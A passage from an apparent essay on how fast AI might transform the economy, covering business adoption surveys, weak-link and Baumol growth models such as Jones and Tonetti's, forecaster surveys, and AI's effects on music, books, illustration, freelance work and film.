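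| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with automatic checks | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| General questions with automatic checks | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

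Training a model on mathematics raised its coding score by 24 points, although the training included almost no programming. Skill transferred between the two fields, but a program can check answers in both. Mathematics training also improved conversation, though the model's score on AlpacaEval 2 was only about half that of one trained directly on conversation. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, scored about the same as the mathematics model, so adding more of these questions didn't close the gap.

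Conversation training, by contrast, improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. In this experiment, skills carried over more readily from open-ended work to easily checked work than the reverse. If AI progress accelerated only in easily checked work, its spread to the rest of the economy would depend on the weaker direction of transfer.

But the models were very small, and another AI judged the conversations. Most of the gains in mathematics and coding appeared after only 1,000 prompts, which suggests that training partly brought out abilities the model already had. The results may not apply to a system far better at mathematics than any person.

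A closer test of Hanson's argument would be whether an AI that excels at mathematics needs fewer examples to learn an unrelated job. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this could happen. While trying to raise its benchmark scores, a narrow AI might discover how to learn from very few examples and keep learning during use. AI could then learn a firm's work much as a new employee does, and an advance in one field could quickly reach many others. AI would still have to wait for feedback wherever experiments or physical work are slow.

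Hanson also points to the lack of economic effects. He says AI is not gaining much ground in most other jobs, and that programmers' total pay has not noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. One reader replied that most employers had not yet completed a full yearly round of reviews and hiring plans since coding agents became useful. Total pay would also rise only if customers wanted enough extra software to offset the smaller amount of labour in each program. The pay figures are therefore weak evidence about what AI can do, though they fit Hanson's view that effects outside AI companies will be slow.

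### Where businesses use AI now

Surveys consistently show that AI use is widespread at large firms and much less common at small ones, but their headline figures differ widely. In April 2026, about 18% of American firms in the US Census Bureau's regular business survey used AI, and the bureau expected this to reach about 22% by autumn. Use was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lower in manufacturing and retail. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (Malik, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same survey, put use at about 7%, but the survey question was narrower then, so the difference overstates how fast AI has spread.

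Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues report much higher use in *Firm Data on AI*, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), 69% of firms across the US, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI, and the share in the US was 78%.

TechInformed explains that two survey results can both be right, one finding that 18% of firms use AI and the other that firms using AI employ 78% of workers, because firms with at least 250 workers make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. Firm size can't easily explain the whole gap, though. If AI were used by every firm with at least 50 workers, and by enough smaller firms to bring the total to 18%, these firms would together employ about 77% of workers. Some firms with at least 50 workers are unlikely to use AI, so the surveys probably also differ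 in what they count as use.

Neither figure measures how much work AI does. The executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. About nine in ten said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% on average, with about two-thirds of the job losses coming from reduced hiring. These forecasts are compatible with a gradual takeoff but would greatly underestimate the changes in most fast ones.

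*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between personal and company-wide benefits. In this McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year before. In the previous year's survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next twelve months. In the 2026 survey, 14% said it had. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) also found that job cuts were rare. It reported that 66% of firms used AI to help people with their tasks, and only 2% had reduced employment.

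The McKinsey survey also asked about agents, AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the share of respondents whose organisations had moved beyond trials and were scaling up agents in each business function. The highest shares were 12% in IT and 11% in knowledge management, and the lowest was 3% in manufacturing.

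However, manufacturing was among the functions where AI users most often reported lower costs. Factories may be saving money with other kinds of AI, such as systems that inspect products or predict faults. The few factories that use AI may also be the ones where it works best.

### Four sectors compared

The table compares four sectors on the factors that seem most likely to affect how soon AI changes them. The last row comes from the McKinsey survey, and the other entries are broad judgements.

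| | Software | Office and legal work | Medicine and drug development | Manufacturing and construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can help with | Writing and testing code | Drafting, searching and summarising | Analysing data and proposing drugs | Design, scheduling and inspection |
| Time to check a result | Seconds to hours for most tests | Minutes for a citation, possibly years for a disputed contract | Days for some laboratory tests, years for many trials | Minutes for a visible defect, years for a building's durability |
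| Physical steps | Few | Few | Experiments, production and treatment | Most of the work |
| Regulation | Light, except in critical systems | Licences, confidentiality and liability | Heavy | Safety rules and building permits |
| Organisations scaling up AI agents | 10% in software engineering | 11% in knowledge management, 5% in risk, legal and compliance | No single comparable figure | 3% in manufacturing |

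Differences within a sector may matter as much as differences between sectors. A hospital can automate billing long before surgery, and a builder can automate cost estimates long before bricklaying. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) supports this broad division between office work and physical work. The AI systems it covers were strongest in language, factual memory and social understanding. Planning actions and keeping track of objects out of sight were among their weakest areas.

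The three-year outcomes below are inferences from these differences, not published forecasts. Here, a fast takeoff means AI comes to outperform leading specialists at nearly all computer-based work within about a year. In a gradual takeoff, AI keeps improving at roughly its present pace and firms adopt it slowly.

Software would probably change first, whether takeoff is fast or gradual. About a fifth of organisations in the McKinsey survey are scaling up coding agents, and 32% have decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves. After three years of a fast takeoff, AI could be writing, testing and maintaining nearly all new software. People would still have to decide what the software should do, and firms would have to trust AI with their data and most important systems. A new firm could do this much sooner than a bank with decades of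 old code.

In a gradual takeoff, AI would write most new code, but people would still specify and review much of it. One reader of Hanson's argument gave the example of an AI that rewrites shared software to run three times faster. Colleagues may never use the new version, because they would have to understand and trust it first. Review could therefore take up a growing share of software work, unless firms find reliable ways to automate it too.

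Office work has few physical barriers, but its results are often harder to check. A program can confirm that accounts balance or that a legal citation exists, but it can't easily tell whether a negotiation could have gone better or whether an argument will persuade a judge. Office work also includes much of the writing and design that AI already does, though creative work has its own limits.

In a fast takeoff, AI could handle most routine drafting, research, bookkeeping and claims processing within three years, at least in new firms and large companies that redesign their work around it. Employment could fall sharply, perhaps starting with new hiring, as the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect. Lawyers and managers might remain responsible for decisions that AI had effectively made. In a gradual takeoff, most people would keep their jobs but finish documents faster, and many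 firms would see little effect on profit until they reorganised.

In medicine, AI could discover far more than reaches patients. Chan and colleagues note that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, getting specialised materials and meeting regulations take time. They add that people also have to manufacture a new vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one by one.

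Three years into a fast takeoff, researchers might have far more promising drug candidates than they could test. Hospitals could already have much better help with diagnosis, record-keeping and treatment plans, if regulators and doctors allowed it. But few new drugs would have completed long trials, because a trial that follows patients for five years can't finish in three, however well the drug is designed. Measuring early signs, such as changes in patients' blood, could shorten some trials, but only if those signs reliably predicted the outcomes patients care about.

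In medicine, a gradual takeoff would mostly change paperwork, the reading of scans and early drug research over the same period. Patients might notice shorter waits or better-informed doctors before new treatments. In the McKinsey survey, respondents in pharmaceuticals and medical products were among the most likely to expect more AI investment over the next year. But faster research in 2027 might not lead to many approved drugs until the 2030s.

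Manufacturing and construction would probably change last, because most of their work needs machines or people in a particular place. In a fast takeoff, factories could soon have much better product designs, schedules and control software. Better software might also make existing robots more useful, but producing millions of new ones would take longer. On building sites, AI's first large effect might be to give workers instructions through a phone or headset, which would let less experienced workers do more skilled jobs. This might become common within three years, but robots probably wouldn't replace most builders in that time.

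A gradual takeoff might be hard to notice on a building site after three years. Factories could become less productive at first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied industrial AI in American manufacturing, using data from 2017 and 2021, and found that firms lost before they gained. The losses fell mainly on older businesses. Adopters held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Today's AI agents may be easier to install than those earlier systems, but a factory would still have to rearrange its production around them.

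## Whether slow sectors would hold back the whole economy

If AI transformed software within a few years but barely touched building sites, the whole economy might still grow slowly. Economists call a task a weak link if production depends on it and it improves slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the O-rings in the space shuttle *Challenger*. These rubber seals became brittle in record cold at the 1986 launch and leaked, and the shuttle exploded.

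### A worked example

Suppose 100 people make a product that takes one day of design and one day of assembly, so 50 designers and 50 assemblers finish 50 units a day. AI then makes design 100 times faster. If nobody changes jobs, output stays at 50, because the assemblers can't handle any more. If designers can become assemblers, each unit takes 1.01 days of work instead of two, and output rises to 99 units a day, while even infinitely fast design would raise it only to 100.

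If design makes up 90% of the two days, the same speed-up cuts the work per unit to about 0.22 days, and output rises about ninefold. Even with faster design, output could rise at most tenfold, because the other 10% of the work would take as long as before.

This assumes that extra design can never make up for missing assembly, but sometimes it can, since a clever design may have fewer parts to assemble. The table shows the factor by which output rises when workers can move freely between the two tasks, for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between them.

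| σ | Half the work 100 times faster | 90% of it 100 times faster | Limit for half | Limit for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.0 | 9.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 17 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 1 | 10 | 63 | none | none |
| 2 | 51 | 90 | none | none |

As with research effort, output has a ceiling only if σ is below 1.

### Baumol's cost disease

After AI has made design, which was half the work, 100 times faster, 99 of the 100 workers are in assembly. Assembly now accounts for 99% of the product's cost instead of half, although it is no slower than before. If design then becomes twice as fast again, output rises by only 0.5%. If AI instead makes 90% of the work 100 times faster, the remaining 10% accounts for 92% of the cost, and doubling the speed of the AI-assisted work again raises output by about 4%.

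Slow sectors can hold back the whole economy through Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. Employers in a sector that doesn't become more productive still have to pay wages that compete with those in sectors that do, so the slow sector's products become relatively expensive. If customers still need those products, the sector takes a growing share of spending, and growth in the whole economy falls towards the rate at which its slowest necessary parts improve.

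When tasks are good substitutes, the opposite happens. With a σ of 2 in the example, 99% of the workers would end up in design, and output would keep rising almost as fast as design improved. Researchers should therefore be able to learn something about σ from whether people spend more or less of their income on a technology that improves very quickly.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this test to computers. Information technology's share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though chips now have some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is what we would expect if σ were below 1. They use a σ of 0.3, partly because a review of many studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at about that level. Other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7.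 Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between individual tasks must be lower than these estimates, because the estimates also include the effect of machines taking over tasks from people.

The falling share is good evidence that computers could not replace the work around them, but it is weaker evidence about AI, which may learn to do that work too.

### What unlimited software would be worth

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the tasks it performs became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 2% with a σ of 0.5, and by less than 1% with a σ of 0.3.

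They then suppose that AI does the same for all cognitive work, which they put at half of what the economy pays to labour, or a third of total output. The gain is still only 18% or 19%. The general formula is:

Output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of output that pays for the automated tasks.

However, the formula keeps the amount of all other work fixed, so it in effect assumes that people who used to do cognitive work stop working. In the example of designers and assemblers, moving workers made the difference between no gain and a doubling. If the displaced office workers all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. That is two and a half times the published figure, though still small given that cognitive work would be free and unlimited. Many people would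 need years to retrain, so the gain in the first few years would probably fall between the two figures.

These calculations also describe a single jump from automating a fixed set of tasks, whereas the growth models describe what happens as that set expands.

### When automation makes growth explode

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017, applies the concept of weak links to the production of both goods and ideas. In their model, the economy grows because machines take over more of the tasks, which lets people concentrate on fewer and fewer weak links. Neither machines nor people get better at any particular task.

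This kind of model produces steady growth if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. With a σ of 0.3, for example, automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks a year would raise output per person by about 2% a year. American income per person has grown at roughly that rate for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Automation can therefore continue for a long time without changing the growth rate, and Conversable Economist suggests that all those inventions may have been necessary just to keep it from falling.

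Explosive growth is possible in the 2017 model if AI takes over every task in making both goods and ideas, because machines could then build more machines and invent better ones without human help. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the model as showing that if people still do some of these tasks, the sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded.

Trammell and Korinek review several economic models and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up growth further but might not be enough on its own. An AI company that had automated its own laboratory would still need factories that could run without people.

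### Jones and Tonetti's evidence from past automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much automation has already contributed to growth. Their data cover American private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture over nearly the same period, and computers, vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017.

To estimate which tasks machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list essential tasks that people could do and that had existed for the whole period, such as fitting a car's windscreen. A language model then estimated how far each task had been automated at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

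Combined with the productivity statistics, these figures imply that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap is at least 9.5 points. A graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices today than in 1950. Most of the benefit of automating a task therefore comes after machines take it over, when performance starts to improve at their faster rate.

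Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have sped up the same third of the tasks, while the rest limited output.

These results depend heavily on the language model's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The paper is marked preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the measurement many times to see how consistent it is.

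### Their simulated future

Their simulation adds a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration.

In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Small changes to the inputs greatly affect these results. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk given about a month later, Jones (2026) shows 13% growth in 2040 for a newer run of the same scenario.

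Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). In their approximation, it equals:

Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

With people improving by 0.5% a year and output growing by 3%, Φ is about 1 for private business and about 2 for computers. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes unless some tasks stay with people permanently. If the other inputs stay the same, the threshold for an explosion is an automation rate of 1.75% a year, almost exactly the rate obtained from the language model. It would be hard to rule out or predict an eventual explosion on this evidence. With a more exact Φ of 0.95 for private business, growth approaches 19% a year even in the slow version, though this takes a very long time.

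Jones and Tonetti also model three outcomes for the last tasks. Machines eventually take over everything, leave 3% of tasks to people forever, or come ever closer to full automation without reaching it. In the slow version, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

That limit is far above current income. The paper's formulas imply that once machines were doing the other 97% of tasks with practically unlimited productivity, income per person would be about 18 times its 2023 level. A permanent weak link would still allow an enormous transformation, even though it would prevent infinite growth.

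### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an interactive model of the world economy, starts from investment in AI rather than the history of automation. Investment in chips, data centres and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supply more labour on each. This raises output, some of which is reinvested in more chips and research.

The model has weak links too. Tasks can be complements, chips and factories cost more to install when companies expand quickly, and users can add a fixed resource such as land. The model also includes limits on energy and on the heat from computing.

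Users can choose between two extreme assumptions, either that displaced workers all move smoothly to tasks AI can't yet do or that they leave work permanently. In the example of the designers and assemblers, output would be 99 units a day under the first assumption and 50 under the second.

Some of the model's simplifications probably make its projected growth too fast. A benevolent planner decides how much to invest, and in the basic version this planner knows exactly what AI will be able to do. Real investors don't know this, and they can't collect all the benefits of research that others copy. Epoch AI offers optional settings for both problems. The model also leaves out shortages of training data. But it also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, which makes projected growth too slow.

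*GATE*'s most important simplification is that it puts all tasks in a single order, which AI works through as effective compute grows. Physical work and office work therefore don't have separate obstacles. Users set how much effective compute full automation requires, so a user who sets a low requirement is assuming that the last weak links will disappear quickly.

### How fast machines take over the last tasks

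The models differ most in their assumptions about how much slow sectors would hold back the economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously economists take weak links. But someone can accept a σ of 0.3 and still expect explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, as it does in the model by Davidson and colleagues.

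The table shows the effect different rates of automation would have if σ is 0.3 and machines are plentiful, so that only the human tasks limit output. It starts from the 19% of tasks that people still did in 2023.

| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Yearly growth in output per person | Tasks left to people after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in private business since 1950 | 2.5% | 16% |
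| 4%, roughly as in the computer industry | 6% | 13% |
| 10% | 16% | 7% |
| 20% | 38% | 2% |

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. By the same arithmetic, 30% growth would require machines to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate.

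That rate is very fast for an economy but not for AI research. If METR's time horizon keeps growing at its recent pace, Tadepalli's estimate implies that AI would take over more than 90% of the remaining research work each year. But this figure covers only work done on a computer. An economy-wide rate would have to include jobs such as rewiring an old building, teaching a kindergarten class or caring for a confused dementia patient at night, all of which Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for decades.

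The best reason to expect faster progress on such jobs is that automating them would become much more valuable. If assembly went from half of a product's cost to 99% of it, a machine that could do assembly would be worth far more, and investors should spend more on developing one. AI researchers could also turn to robotics once they ran out of profitable computer work to automate. Past weak links attracted less effort because the same engineers had plenty of easier work.

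But money can't remove every kind of weak link. AI won't create more land, and some customers will insist on a human nurse or athlete. A country might also refuse to let AI make certain decisions, even if it would make them well. A few such tasks would be enough to keep growth finite. Growth would stay near 2%, though, only if people kept a large share of all necessary work or gave it up very slowly.

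Jones warns that weak links might delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm, because an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI made anyone much richer. Economic output can also be a poor measure of AI's benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that if AI research could add decades of healthy life, this might matter more than any effect AI had on economic growth.

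### What has happened in software

Software development is a useful test because AI has already sped up one of its main tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. Someone still has to decide what a program should do, review the code, test it and get it to customers.

The numbers are about what a weak-link model would predict. With a σ of 0.3, a 2.8-fold rise in coding would produce 30% more releases if coding made up about half the cost of a release and the amount of other work stayed the same. Under the same assumptions, even unlimited code would increase releases by only about 35%. This doesn't prove that σ is 0.3, since a different σ would fit the same numbers if coding made up a different share of the cost.

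Strictly fixed proportions fit this evidence less well, because developers would then have no use for code that the rest of the process couldn't handle. Some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Some may be padding, or may be waiting for review. The 180% figure is the top of a range, so the gap between code and releases may be smaller for a typical project.

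The figures also don't show how long the gap will last. Most of the remaining steps happen on a computer, and AI agents can already do some testing and review. If releases caught up with code over the next year or two, software's weak links would prove temporary. A lasting gap would give more reason to doubt rapid growth in other industries, because few of them have as little physical work or as light regulation as software.

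### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper led by the economist Ezra Karger, asked five groups how AI would affect the American economy. The groups were academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), included 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

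The median respondent in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Forecasts by government agencies and private firms were typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, so 2.5% still implied some benefit from AI.

Respondents also considered slower and faster scenarios for AI. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth* (2026) reports that economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 in that scenario, compared with 2.4% in 2025. The experts' overall forecast was around 4%. They also expected a smaller share of adults to be in the labour force.

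If the economy grew 3.5% a year for 25 years, it would end up about 31% larger than if it grew 2.4% a year. That would be a major change by ordinary standards, but 3.5% is far below the 19% a year in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. It is also much closer to Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation than to their fast one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

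Respondents disagreed mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how capable it would become. Marginal Revolution quotes a calculation that differences between the scenarios account for only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts. The survey closed months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Economists might now think the rapid scenario more likely, but their growth forecasts for that scenario might not change much, because an AI that outperforms people at many tasks may still leave plenty of weak links.

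## How creative work would change

Creative work has few of the weak links that slow down medicine or construction. Books, songs, pictures, films and games are mostly digital, and people rarely need official approval to release them. But a program can't check whether a song is any good, so AI gets less of the automatic feedback that helps it improve at mathematics and code. People have to judge creative work, they have limited time for it, and some care whether a person made it.

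### Limited audience time

Suppose a streaming service has a million songs and its users play them a billion times a month, so the average song gets 1,000 plays. If the number of songs rises tenfold but people spend no more time listening, the average falls to 100. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that streaming services pay royalties from a finite pool of revenue, so pay per song falls as well.

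But the average doesn't show which songs lose plays. If the nine million new songs attract only 2% of plays, the original million still get 980 plays each, and the new ones get about two each. If listeners choose among all ten million at random, the original songs lose 90% of their plays. Musicians' incomes therefore depend much more on how much listening time AI songs take than on how many AI songs exist.

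### Music

Deezer, a French streaming service, has software that detects fully AI-generated tracks. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* report some of its earlier figures. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) gives the most recent ones.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks uploaded each day | Share of all uploads | Share of all plays |
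|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Even AI tracks' small share of plays overstates people's interest in them. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, mostly generated by bots to collect royalties. If that is still true, human plays of AI tracks may make up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on the service. The Decoder reports that a North Carolina man pleaded guilty to collecting more than eight million dollars this way with hundreds of thousands of AI songs.

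However, Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and playlists, so the figures don't measure what people would choose if the service treated all music alike. Deezer also sells its detection software, which gives it a reason to draw attention to the problem. The figures also leave out songs people make with some help from AI. According to a *Rolling Stone* investigation, leading producers have been using AI generators without admitting it.

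Many listeners have AI music without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet among some 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one such track. AI tracks could still be a small share of people's libraries. If they made up only 0.17% of tracks and were spread at random, about 57% of people with 500 tracks would have at least one.

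A few AI songs have done well. Simpson reports in *Daily deliveries keep increasing* that a song made with the AI music generator Suno reached number one on the American iTunes chart in April 2026. Few people still buy music on iTunes, so the song may not have needed many sales to top the chart.

### Books

AI books have taken a much larger share of their market. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied e-books on Amazon, where monthly releases roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. They ran AI detection software on more than 50,000 randomly chosen titles. It found almost no AI text in books from 2022, but some in 30% of new books in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

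Books with AI text had fewer readers and lower ratings on average, although the gap in readership narrowed over time. Much of the gap arose because inexperienced and less popular authors were more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained.

Readers still gained from the extra choice. Using a model of how people choose between books, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, put the long-run gain from AI at a quarter to a half. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the large revision is a reason for caution about both. The latest summary in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) says only that the gain was modest.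 It also reports that writers who were active before language models arrived have released more books since, without writing fewer books that contain no AI text.

Those authors may be earning less from each book. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to daily sales. In 20% of the novels, software identified more than a quarter of the text as AI-written. These novels earned 11% of revenue around their launch. Their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

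Over roughly the same period, the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling novel fell by more than half. This comparison exaggerates the effect of AI because every novel in the sample came out in 2023 or later. The number on sale was bound to grow from a low base, and novels usually sell less as they age.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, counting only pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales. Revenue per selling novel was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. Among novels with no detected AI text, it fell in every genre except fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI had spread latest and least and revenue per novel rose by 35%. AI books taking sales from human authors would produce this pattern, but the study can't rule out the effects of other changes between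 2023 and 2025.

The two studies are compatible, because an author can publish more books and earn less from each. Readers can also benefit from more choice while the typical writer ends up worse off.

### Illustration and freelance work

The best-designed studies of AI images cover much older systems. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, examined a large marketplace for stock images. In December 2022, it began to accept AI images in some categories but not in others, where brand names raised legal problems. In the categories that accepted them, the number of new images each month rose by 78% and sales by 39%, relative to the other categories. Buyers got more variety, but about 23% of the artists who didn't use AI left. In small niches, production shifted almost entirely to AI.

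*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, after the release of an image generator in October 2022. Within about a month, AI accounted for 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics, because it struggled to keep characters consistent from panel to panel. Relative to comic artists, illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1%, and those who linked to commercial sites cut theirs by 14.3%. Viewers also bookmarked their illustrations less often.

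The illustrators most exposed to AI moved away from the subjects it copied most and drew characters from a wider range of series. They could do this because AI had spread unevenly. The comic artists' advantage was also technical, so it may not last as image generators become more consistent.

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 378 professionals, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those who answered, 54% said AI had reduced their income and 80% said they were competing with it. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to take part, since 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it at work. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

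Artists in poorer countries may have less freedom to refuse to use AI. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, ten used AI and seven said it was replacing human work. One designer said AI could make a logo in at most 15 minutes, a job that used to take three to five days.

Studies of the first years after ChatGPT's release found that freelance writing was among the hardest-hit kinds of work. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which reviews this research, online job posts for writing and coding work that AI could do fell by 21% relative to more manual work, and posts for image creation fell by 17%.

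OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork have published newer figures, though both have an interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, found that job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as all job posts on Upwork between early 2023 and early 2025. The share of posts for video and animation grew by about a third over the same period, then rose again over the following year to almost 10%.

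Chin and colleagues also compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire freelancers for on Upwork. In 43 of 63 types of work, the type lost share on Upwork if it was relatively common on ChatGPT and gained share if it wasn't. The other 20 didn't fit this pattern, so AI use alone can't explain the changes. Clients also offered budgets about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other work in the same category, but those projects may be larger, so the budgets don't show that freelancers earn more per hour.

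### Film, games and union agreements

Unions have more influence over feature films than over self-published books because a film needs many people and a lot of money. Hollywood's writers and actors both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. In 2026 they reached new agreements without striking. The Associated Press' *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that both unions' contracts last four years instead of the usual three.

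The actors' contract covers "synthetic performers", characters that AI creates without copying a particular actor. Studios state that they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value". According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, the union can negotiate with any production that plans to use one, but the two sides did not define "significant additional value". That standard could protect actors less as synthetic performers improve, especially if a lower cost counts as value.

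Separate rules cover digital copies of real actors. Producers need a business reason to scan an actor and can't use the copy to replace that actor during a strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Television animation has its own agreement, which runs until June 2030. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, union president Sean Astin says no agreement can "make studios produce more or make audiences watch". If viewers spend more of their time on AI videos made outside the studios, union rules will cover less of what people watch.

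Games are probably harder for AI to make than single pictures or songs. Art, sound, story and code all have to fit together and respond to whatever a player does, and someone has to play a game for hours to find out whether it is fun. By analogy with comics, this difficulty may protect game developers for a while, even as AI takes over parts of their work, such as background art or minor dialogue. Once AI can keep a whole game consistent, one person might be able to make a game that now takes a large team.

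### Copyright and licences

Copyright could slow the adoption of AI in creative work if courts require AI companies to pay for the works they train on, or if businesses avoid AI output that they can't legally own.

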